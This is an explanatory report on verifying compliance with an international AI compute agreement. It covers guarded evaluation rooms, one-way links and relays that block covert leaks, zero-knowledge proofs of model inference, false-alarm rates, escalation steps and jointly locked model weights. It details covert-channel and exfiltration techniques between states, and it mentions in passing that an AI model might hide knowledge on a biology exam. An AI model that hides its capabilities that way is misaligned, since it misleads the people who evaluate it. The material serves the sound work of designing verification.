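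Researchers at Princeton University tried to get around this by building an information barrier with the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, when nobody could have sabotaged it with warhead inspections in mind. But a chip that old can't run a language model, which needs some of the most complex chips in existence. Cankaya therefore recommends that the field put very little effort into general-purpose chips that both rivals could trust.

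### How one verdict gets out

Suppose B challenges the hash of 150 packets that A's site sent on Monday. In Cankaya's design, the evaluation room is inside A's data centre and holds three small groups of computers, one belonging to A, one to B and one to a third country. The groups use different hardware and share as little software as possible, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

The challenge enters the room over a one-way fibre link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. A also attaches splitters on both sides of the isolator and watches for light travelling the wrong way. There should be none, so any detection raises the alarm.

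A then supplies the 150 packets and the private manifest entries. Splitters send identical copies to all three groups, so A can't send one record to B's computers and a different one to the third country's. Each group runs the full check on its own copy and produces its own result.

A's and B's computers must produce the same verdict before anything leaves the environment. If the check passes, the states can limit the output to the challenged hash. A splitter on B's outgoing fibre gives A a copy of what B's computers are trying to send, and A compares it bit by bit with the output of its own computers. If the two differ, A's equipment holds the message back and the states investigate. B's computers can therefore block a verdict by sending something different, which counts towards the leak budget. But they can't get a different message out unless they have also taken over A's computers.

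Even a message with the right bits could contain a secret. B's computers could slightly vary the brightness, wavelength or timing of the light pulses, and a specially designed receiver could read these variations. The message therefore goes through a relay that A runs. The relay turns the light into electrical bits and sends the same bits out again with its own laser, in batches or after random delays, so none of the variations reach B's government.

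B now has to worry that A's relay will change a "fail" to a "pass". To detect this, another splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to B's computers in the room, which compare it with what they sent. This doesn't fully solve B's problem, because those computers can only report tampering through the same relay. The network taps have the same difficulty, and Cankaya's draft lists a secure alarm channel for them as an open question.

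B's computers could sign every verdict with a secret key and stop sending verdicts if they detect tampering. A couldn't forge later verdicts, and B's government would notice that they had stopped. But many signature methods include a random number chosen by the signer, and B's computers could choose it so that the signature carries a few bits of A's secrets. The states would need a method that allows only one valid signature for each message. A could then check the signature with B's public key and know that nothing is hidden in it.

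Nobody has built such a room for AI. Splitters and one-way links are ordinary commercial products, and a few prototypes have tested related ideas. TrustGuard places a small device, the sentry, between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic before letting a result out. The system has been tested in simulation, and a prototype sentry took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that a mathematical proof of correctness is realistic. But TrustGuard needs one sentry that everybody trusts. Another project, SAFER PATH, spreads a program over many untrusted processors. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it couldn't test how much protection different hardware would add.

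### A replay machine that doesn't know the answer

B may not fully trust its own equipment either. Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which B may have to buy from a country it distrusts. Cankaya's draft splits the job between a simple controller, which B can secure, and a fast machine, which it can't. The controller gives the fast machine the inputs but not the result that A claims, because sabotaged software could return that result without doing the computation. The controller then compares the machine's output with A's claim.

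This makes one of the faster replay methods harder to use. Karvonen's team saves time by feeding A's answer into the model along with the request, but that gives the fast machine the answer. B could accept the slower method and have the fast machine generate every token. Or A could include some of the model's intermediate values in its private manifest. The fast machine wouldn't have these values, so even with the answer it would have to run the model to reproduce them.

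### Leaks that bypass the fibres

Splitters and relays control only what travels through the fibres. B's computers hold A's weights and customers' requests in readable form. Like all electronics, these computers give off radio waves and heat, and their power use varies.

A's servers have the same weakness, since A could use radio or power lines to get the results of hidden work past the taps. According to Cankaya's draft, keeping secret signals from the servers below about a kilobit per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But in the evaluation room, a leak of even a few bits can matter. At one kilobit per second, B's computers could send B a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second.

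A's main advantage is that the room is small. Three racks of equipment may be enough, because the room only processes samples and no customers are waiting for the results. A can shield three racks and guard them day and night, which would be far too expensive for 200,000 accelerators.

Several practical problems remain. The computers' power cables can carry signals out. Both states have to accept the device that produces the data before the first splitter copies them. They also need a safe way to install B's computers and load new evaluation programs. Inspectors and guards could carry secrets out, so Cankaya suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. At the end, A would want to wipe or destroy B's computers before they go back to B, because their memory may contain A's weights.

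### Hashes from the network taps

B's network taps offer an even better opportunity for spying than the evaluation room, because they handle all of A's traffic instead of a few samples. Cankaya and colleagues place the tap inside a larger unit, the Secure Gateway Device, which handles outgoing hashes much like verdicts. A gets a copy of every hash through a splitter and computes the same hash from its own record of the traffic. Each input has only one correct hash, so B's hash processor can't choose what to send. The hashes then pass through A's relay, which removes any signals in the timing or the light. A splitter after the relay lets B's processor check that A hasn't changed them.

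The Secure Gateway Device also has to stop A from hiding data in its ordinary traffic. Every network packet has a header with delivery details, and A's software can choose some of these freely. For example, when A's site opens a connection to an outside server, it typically picks one of about 28,000 port numbers. Each choice can carry almost 15 bits of hidden data.

A component called an active warden overwrites such fields with random numbers and sets unused space to zero. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right program. The two states jointly generate the random numbers using a coin-flip protocol, so neither can hide a message in them. Both can check through splitters that the warden used the right values. They prepare the numbers in bulk beforehand so that packets don't have to wait.

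A could also hide data in the timing of its packets. Suppose the device collects packets for 10 milliseconds and then releases them. On a link of 100 gigabits per second, each window fits up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so A could still convey about 19 bits per window by choosing how many packets to send. It could convey far more by choosing the order in which packets from different connections leave. Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the order and the number of packets per connection. A could then still signal by opening and closing connections, but at a much lower rate.

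One estimate puts the cost of a demonstration device at about that of employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Other researchers have already turned a commercial network switch into an active warden that works on 100-gigabit links, but that switch is programmable. A warden built from fixed circuits would give an attacker less to exploit, but nobody has built one yet.

### Who controls the room

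Cankaya's design puts both states' computers in one room on A's territory. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* includes two simpler arrangements, in which one state supplies the computers and the other controls the enclosure around them.

If A computes inside an enclosure that B controls, only A's machine reads A's data. B decides what goes in and out, so the machine can't get the expected answer from another computer. B could also wipe the machine's memory beforehand and admit only data that match earlier hashes. But B could hide antennas in the walls to pick up signals the machine gives off while it runs A's model, so A would have to inspect the walls and add its own shielding.

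If B runs its own machine inside an enclosure that A controls, B has more reason to believe the result. But the machine reads A's secrets, so A depends on the splitters, the relay and the shielding to keep them from leaking. B also takes a risk, because its machine may hold secret test questions, and A could open it, or keep it if the agreement collapses. In both arrangements, the state that controls the enclosure can stop the other's machine from sending anything out, but it is also in the best position to spy on that machine.

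The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would give neither state this position, and would replace many small rooms with one heavily guarded building. If A had 30 sites, and each site's room had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 26 percent.

Cankaya's draft still favors a room at each site for protecting A's secrets, because A's data then never leave the site, even in encrypted form. B might copy encrypted data on their way to a neutral country and keep them until it can break the encryption. This worry became more serious in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A single building would also hold several states' secrets, so a leak there could do much more damage than a leak from one of A's rooms.

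### Proofs instead of a room

A could avoid the room by sending B a zero-knowledge proof that a registered model produced the recorded answer. All computation on secret data would happen on A's own machines, and B would check the proof at home. The network taps would still handle A's traffic, so B's outgoing hashes would need the same controls as before.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and every entry in the result is a long sum. Many proof systems check these sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose A claims that a function f of two inputs adds up to H over all four combinations of 0 and 1:

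H = f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1)

A sends B a low-degree polynomial g(t), which should equal f(t,0) + f(t,1). B checks that g(0) + g(1) = H, then picks a random number r and asks A to show that g(r) is correct. If H is false, A can pass B's check only by sending a false g. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false g almost certainly gives a false value at r, and A has to defend another false claim. After one more round, B only has to compare a single value of f with A's commitment. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. In practice, A usually derives the random numbers from a hash of the proof so far, so it can finish without waiting for B.

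Checking a proof takes little computation compared with making one. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model, which can require more memory than an accelerator has. Proofs also need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, whereas AI chips are designed for fast, approximate arithmetic.

Cankaya's draft bases its cost estimates on zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That is still fast enough for random checks. One accelerator can make about 108 such proofs a day, so 28 of A's 200,000 accelerators could supply 3,000 a day. Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, so the same number of proofs would need only 280 accelerators.

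Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November and suggested that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. FlashProve is open source. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another system the same month and compared it with FlashProve. The table converts the reported speeds to the time one chip needs for 1,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because the chips differ.

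| System | Model tested | Chip | Time for 1,000 tokens | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Nvidia A100 | 392 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 23 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | Nvidia H100 | 9 seconds | Yes |

At this speed, a single H100 could run FlashProve on 3,000 passages of 1,024 tokens in under eight hours. But by default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the passage, so B would have checked 3,000 tokens rather than 3,000 answers. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer to a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve also doesn't verify the random draw that picks each token. A could therefore still hide data by choosing among plausible tokens.

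Sable proves the whole answer, including the random draw, and has handled texts of up to 16,384 tokens. B could check 3,000 proofs of 4,096 tokens each in about 16 hours on one ordinary processor core. However, every proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which B would collect within a week at 3,000 a day. For now, Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's commitment also has a limit. It can cover 688,127 batches, which would last about 15 years at 24 passages per batch and 3,000 passages a day.

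A would also have to trust that FlashProve hides its weights. A computer has checked the mathematical proof that the protocol hides them, but the developers have only tested the program that implements the protocol. A can study the program's code and run it on its own machines.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

FlashProve and Sable convert the model an AI company normally runs to a version that uses only whole numbers, and they prove what that version computes. The converted version sometimes chooses different tokens from the original. In Solberg's test of the 32-billion-parameter model, the converted version's most probable token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's choice differed from the original's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

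If A served the original model, it couldn't prove many of its honest answers. So A would have to switch its customers to the whole-number version, which may be acceptable for some models. Two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

The other option is to reproduce the chips' rounding inside the proof. Cankaya has shown that software can imitate this rounding, but Cankaya's draft calls doing so inside a zero-knowledge proof an open and intricate problem.

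Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a missing proof can also leak information. Whether A can prove an answer depends on hidden values inside the model, so B could learn about these values from a pattern of failures. Song's system leaves the original model unchanged and proves randomly chosen pieces of its computation, with some tolerance for rounding. It took 450 seconds of GPU time in a test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

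This system is meant for customers who suspect that a company is secretly using a cheaper model. With the default settings, the company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. State B couldn't accept that, because A could fill the replaced tokens with hidden data. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 percent requires checking 2,073 samples instead of 315, which makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Even 10 percent would leave A far more room for hidden data than the replay methods do.

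B may also have to know more about A's model than A wants to reveal. zkLLM hides the weights but requires B to know the architecture, such as the number of layers. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture too, but only for convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images.

### What proofs can't replace

B also needs to know that the answer in the proof is the one the tap hashed on Monday, so A has to prove the hashing too. This appears to take little time. Solberg measured about 2.8 microseconds for the main part of proving one step of the hash function BLAKE3, which processes 64 bytes. An answer of 2,000 tokens, each with 200 bytes of packaging, would need about 6,250 steps, or less than 0.02 seconds, plus the time to commit to the data. The taps would have to use BLAKE3 as well.

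Like replay, a proof can't detect a registered model doing something forbidden. Party A could also run an agreed AI inspector on the hidden text and prove the inspector's verdict, but each check would then need a second proof.

Proofs don't help if B's questions have to stay secret, because A has to run the model on the questions itself to make the proof, so it would see B's entire biology test. B could use proofs to check A's stored records, but the two states would still need a guarded room for any test that A mustn't see.

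## When a check fails or a party refuses

Whether State B checks a record in a guarded room or through a proof, some checks will fail even if State A has followed every rule, and the failure alone doesn't reveal the cause. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists three possible causes: an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip, or evaluation software that misjudged an unusual case. A has less reason to fear exposure if B dismisses failures as glitches, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if B treats every failure as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

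### What each failure suggests

| Event | If someone is cheating | If nobody is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A can't produce a record | A deleted evidence of undeclared work | A disk failed and A had no spare copy |
| The record doesn't match its hash | A rewrote the record after the tap hashed it | The stored copy is damaged |
| A replay gives a different answer | A ran another model or hid data in the answer | A chip was faulty, or A's log has a wrong entry |
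| The two sides' computers disagree | B is trying to leak a secret, or A is covering up a violation | One computer has a fault or a software bug |
| A refuses an evaluation | A knows it would fail | The evaluation would expose an unrelated secret |

An honest Prover can almost always prevent the first two failures. Suppose 0.1 percent of A's stored records are unreadable at any time. With 1,000 checks a day, A would fail about once a day. If A kept a second copy on separate equipment, it would fail about once in three years. A can also rehash its records regularly and repair damaged ones before B asks for them. A has little excuse for blaming a faulty tap, because it compares the tap's hashes with its own as they arrive and can object at once. It is therefore reasonable that A fails the challenge outright in both cases under Cankaya's rules.

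A replay mismatch is harder to judge, because A may not know that anything went wrong. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without an error signal. Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare, citing studies that found up to one or thirty memory errors per billion hours of operation. But according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days while training a model on 16,000 chips. That is a much higher rate, about 290 per billion chip-hours. At that rate, A's 200,000 accelerators would have about 1.4 such faults a day.

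One wrong answer among 17 billion would probably never come up in a random check, but a chip with a lasting defect can spoil many answers. If A took a week to find each defective chip, about ten defective chips would be in use at any time. If each one spoiled every answer from a group of 16 chips that run a model together, 0.08 percent of the site's answers would be wrong. This estimate is pessimistic, since most defects appear only now and then, but it makes a false alarm rate of around 0.1 percent plausible.

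A chip fault can also corrupt one segment of a training run. B's rerun of that segment then won't match A's next checkpoint, just as if A had added undeclared data. Google estimated that silent corruption would affect the training of its Gemini model every week or two.

When the computers in the evaluation room disagree, the third country's machines can help show whose computers to investigate. If B's computers repeatedly disagree with the other two groups, A has reason to suspect exfiltration, since each deliberate fault can carry information. If A's computers are the ones that keep disagreeing, B should suspect a cover-up. The majority can be wrong, however, because two groups of computers can have the same bug.

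### How many alarms are real

Suppose that B makes 1,000 random checks a day and that 0.01 percent of A's records break the rules. Each check detects a violation 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest records. Then, on an average day,

real flags = 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.095

false flags = 1,000 × 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 1.0

share of flags that are real = 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 1.0) ≈ 9%

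The check correctly clears 99.9 percent of honest records, but honest records outnumber violations by so much that about ten out of eleven flags are false. If violations were ten times as common, about half the flags would be real.

B can repeat the check on each flagged record. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, it will flag only one in a thousand of the false alarms again, and 99 percent of the remaining flags will be real. If the same errors tend to recur, repeating the check helps much less.

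| False flags that recur in the repeat | Share of remaining flags that are real |
|---|---|
| All | 8% |
| Half | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 (independent errors) | 99% |

Repeating the check also lets some violations through. If B drops every flag that doesn't recur, its overall detection rate falls from 95 to about 90 percent.

Repeating the run on different hardware makes the errors in the two runs more independent. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes intermittent faults that can return under the same temperature, workload or power conditions, so a second run on the same machine may go wrong in the same way. A machine with different chips and separately written software would probably not produce the same error.

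But repeating the replay cannot clear a record if the error happened on A's own server. Suppose a defective chip gave a customer a wrong answer. The tap recorded that answer, and every correct replay will contradict it. A wrong entry in A's log has the same effect. The two states then have to test A's explanation. If A says it logged a batch of 32 requests when there were 33, a replay with 33 should match exactly. A's attempts at this must be limited. If A could pick any of 256 batch sizes afterwards, it could hide up to 8 bits of data in each answer.

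If A blames a chip, the states can run test calculations on it under the same load and temperature. A lasting defect will probably show up again, but a bit flipped by a cosmic ray leaves no trace, so some honest failures will never have a proven cause.

### Hiding among the false alarms

A cheating Prover could exploit this uncertainty by keeping its violations rare enough to look like ordinary faults, as critics of Cankaya's draft warned about AI inspectors. One critic adds that the detector itself produces the false alarms, so its error rate limits what any later investigation can establish, no matter who investigates.

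An agreed limit on faults affects how much cheating is likely to go unnoticed. With one false flag a day, an honest A would expect 30 flags in a 30-day month. If the states agree that more than 42 flags in a month put A under suspicion, an honest A would exceed that limit by chance in fewer than 2 percent of months. If 0.1 percent of A's records broke the rules, A would exceed the limit in about 98 percent of months. At 0.01 percent, which is still 1.7 million forbidden requests a day, A would exceed it in only about 5 percent of months. At that rate, B would typically need more than a year to become suspicious from flag counts alone.

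Reducing false alarms helps more than adjusting the limit. If better equipment brought them down to 3 a month and the states set the limit at 7, an honest A would exceed it in only about 1 percent of months. With a violation rate of 0.01 percent, A would exceed it in about 24 percent of months.

Cankaya recommends that the states test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They should also agree on a procedure for disclosing more and more information until they can attribute the failure to either a technical error or malice. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, offers a precedent for the testing. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that pace would be too slow for AI and recommends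 short cycles of joint tests, with threat models agreed in advance and independent replication.

A can also exploit the testing by running poor equipment during the trials. The states may then agree on a fault limit that is too generous, and once A has repaired the equipment, it can commit violations without exceeding the limit. B should base the limit on the fault rate a careful operator can achieve, and lower it as the equipment improves.

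Cankaya's answer mostly works for hashes and exact replay, where failures usually have concrete causes, such as a wrong log entry or a software bug that engineers can reproduce. The few failures that remain unexplained can count towards the fault limit. The answer is much weaker for AI inspectors that judge whether someone used a registered model for a forbidden purpose. Suppose an inspector flags 200 invented comments about an election. They could be propaganda or material for a study of propaganda, and reading all 200 may not settle which. The same critic considers the ambiguity worst in audits of finished models, where a poor result on a biology exam may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is hiding it. Current methods cannot guarantee a clear attribution in every case, and Cankaya leaves the content of the investigation for later work.

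### Steps of escalation

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in increasingly severe steps. B would first ask for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts from both states. According to studies of arms control, such commissions have helped clear up misunderstandings before they became crises. At this stage A could correct a log entry, and the evaluation room could repeat the check on other hardware.

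If the failure remains, B can concentrate its checks on the part of the site where it occurred. This is the best defence against a cheat who hides among false alarms, as long as the violations are clustered. Suppose 0.01 percent of A's records break the rules, and all of them come from 1 percent of its servers. On those servers, 1 percent of records break the rules, and by the sampling formula 300 extra checks there have about a 94 percent chance of catching one. The same 300 checks spread over the whole site would have about a 3 percent chance. A could avoid this by spreading the forbidden work evenly, but that would involve more servers and probably more people.

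Nuclear inspectors do something similar. After some ambiguous findings, the International Atomic Energy Agency recounts a facility's entire stock of nuclear material, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the delay and expense as an advantage, because they give the Prover a reason to keep its records in order.

The next step is to let the computers inside the closed environment examine more data. They could check the whole batch or all the private manifest entries for that day, while still sending out only a verdict. Baker and colleagues would also let the tests send out more information if necessary, but they warn that a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. It is therefore safer to let the computers examine everything they can before allowing more information to leave the closed environment.

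If the automated checks still can't resolve the matter, Harack and colleagues would bring in human assessors. They can use context that a narrow test misses, and B may trust them more than a program. Human assessors are most useful for short material, such as the instructions for a task or a few pages of code.

A would first have to approve which parts of the data the assessors may see. Each assessor then works in a guarded facility and may send out only one bit per judgement, "compliant" or "not compliant". Sending it requires no computer network. Harack and colleagues suggest that the assessor could even raise a flag visible to both states from outside the building. Several assessors would make the result more reliable. If each is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of five is right 99 percent of the time. The facility need only release the majority's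 verdict. Their independence is doubtful if the assessors' own governments have a stake in the result.

Afterwards, assessors would have to accept at least a temporary ban on working for states and leading AI companies. In the most extreme version, they would live and work for years in an isolated place that A has inspected. Harack and colleagues consider this extreme version unworkable in most cases, but think a state might accept it to prevent an important agreement from collapsing. To lighten the burden, assessors could see the most sensitive material early in their service, then work on less sensitive cases while the restrictions last.

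In an emergency that can't wait for assessors, B could demand that A switch off some or all of its data centres during the investigation. This would rule out a continuing violation at the declared sites, but A would lose a great deal if the alarm were false. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a cheat can't build a large violation out of many small ones. Daley gives stricter inspections and the suspension of market access as examples of graduated consequences. Such penalties will sometimes fall on an honest Prover, so they should stay small while the cause is uncertain.

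### A model that both states lock

An investigation achieves little if A is already using the forbidden model. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that keeps the model locked until the checks are over. As the weights leave the training machines, trusted hardware encrypts them with two keys, one from each state, so neither state can read them alone. The encrypted model goes to a neutral data centre, where both states supply their keys to the protected machines that run the checks. If the model passes, B gives its key to A, and A unlocks its own copy. B never gets A's key, so it can't read the model.

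If the results are inconsistent, B can withhold its key until A explains them. A has paid for the training and wants its model, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. The scheme depends on hardware that always recognises and encrypts weights as they leave. If A can get an unencrypted copy out through a side channel, it no longer needs B's key.

B could also use the lock to harm A. If A's new model is six months ahead of its rivals and B spends three months raising doubts about the results, A loses half its lead without breaking any rule. B could demand secrets in exchange for the key. If the agreement collapsed during the dispute, A would presumably never get the model and would have to train it again.

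The states could limit this abuse by dividing the second lock among several parties. Harack and colleagues discuss shared keys for a related scheme in which chips need a regular licence to run. They warn that if every key is necessary, each holder has a veto, and destroying one key blocks everything. For a locked model, the states could require A's key plus any two of three others, held by B and two neutral states. The neutral states could then release the model if B stalled, and nobody could read it without A. But B would have to trust them not to release a dangerous model under pressure from A. The states could also limit the abuse by requiring B to give a specific reason for withholding its key within, say, two weeks, and having the commission judge whether the reason was good enough.

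Because the agreement is mutual, A holds a key to B's models too. Fear of retaliation may restrain both states, though less so if one state's models are much more valuable.

### When the Prover says no

A may reject an evaluation after reading its code. A dishonest Prover refuses because it would fail the test, but an honest one may also refuse because the test would expose an unrelated secret, as in the camouflage example. What B can infer from a refusal depends on how often each kind of Prover would refuse.

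Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is cheating, and that a cheating Prover would refuse this evaluation 80 percent of the time. If an honest Prover would refuse 20 percent of the time, a refusal raises B's estimate to 31 percent. If an honest Prover would refuse 2 percent of the time, it raises the estimate to 82 percent. Refusals therefore become stronger evidence of cheating as the agreement removes the honest reasons for them.

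Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat a party that won't cooperate. The other states can presume that it is hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make refusal itself a violation. Either rule suits routine challenges, because the states have already agreed on the procedure and it reveals only a verdict, so an honest Prover has little reason to withhold a record. An automatic penalty would be unfair for new evaluations, because B could write a test that exposes a military secret and force A to choose between revealing the secret and accepting the penalty.

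A fairer rule for new evaluations would let A refuse if it names the general subject it wants to protect and offers another way to test the same compliance question. If A keeps rejecting substitutes, its refusals start to look like evasion. Harack and colleagues expect other states to infer evasion when a Prover rejects a perfectly reasonable evaluation. The commission, or neutral reviewers if the code is secret, would have to decide what is reasonable. After a refusal, they could also investigate B by checking its test for hidden probes.

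A refusal can also reveal a secret. If A rejected camouflage tests only when its model couldn't recognise the pattern, each refusal would tell B that the model had failed. A should therefore reject every question about camouflage, whatever the answer would be.

The parties could also agree on a fixed number of exemptions. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could initially exclude a few sensitive sites or tasks from some checks, and reduce the number over time. An honest Prover then has fewer reasons to refuse anything else. However, A could hide violations in the exempt sites, and B would learn from the number of exemptions A uses roughly how much of A's computing is sensitive.

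### How much doubt to accept

A state must decide how many ambiguous cases it will tolerate, even if better instruments can reduce their number. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. As Daley recounts, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some signals would need an on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt each government could accept, weighed against the opportunities for spying that every inspection would create.

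Science limited the range of reasonable positions on a nuclear test ban. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and experts could estimate how hard that would be. But opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating made the treaty unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard the trick was and what a state would risk by trying it. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, expects the same dispute over AI, where critics could present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

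States A and B would face such a choice over the fault limit. With a limit of 42 flags a month, B accepts a good chance of missing 1.7 million forbidden requests a day. With a limit of 35, B would notice violations sooner but would also suspect an honest A in about one month in six. Which error is worse depends on what the forbidden requests could do and how much a false accusation would damage relations.

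Negotiators of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections. Two states that couldn't agree on how far to trust AI inspectors could make a similar compromise by banning unregistered models, which replay can detect, and leaving out rules on how each side uses the registered ones.
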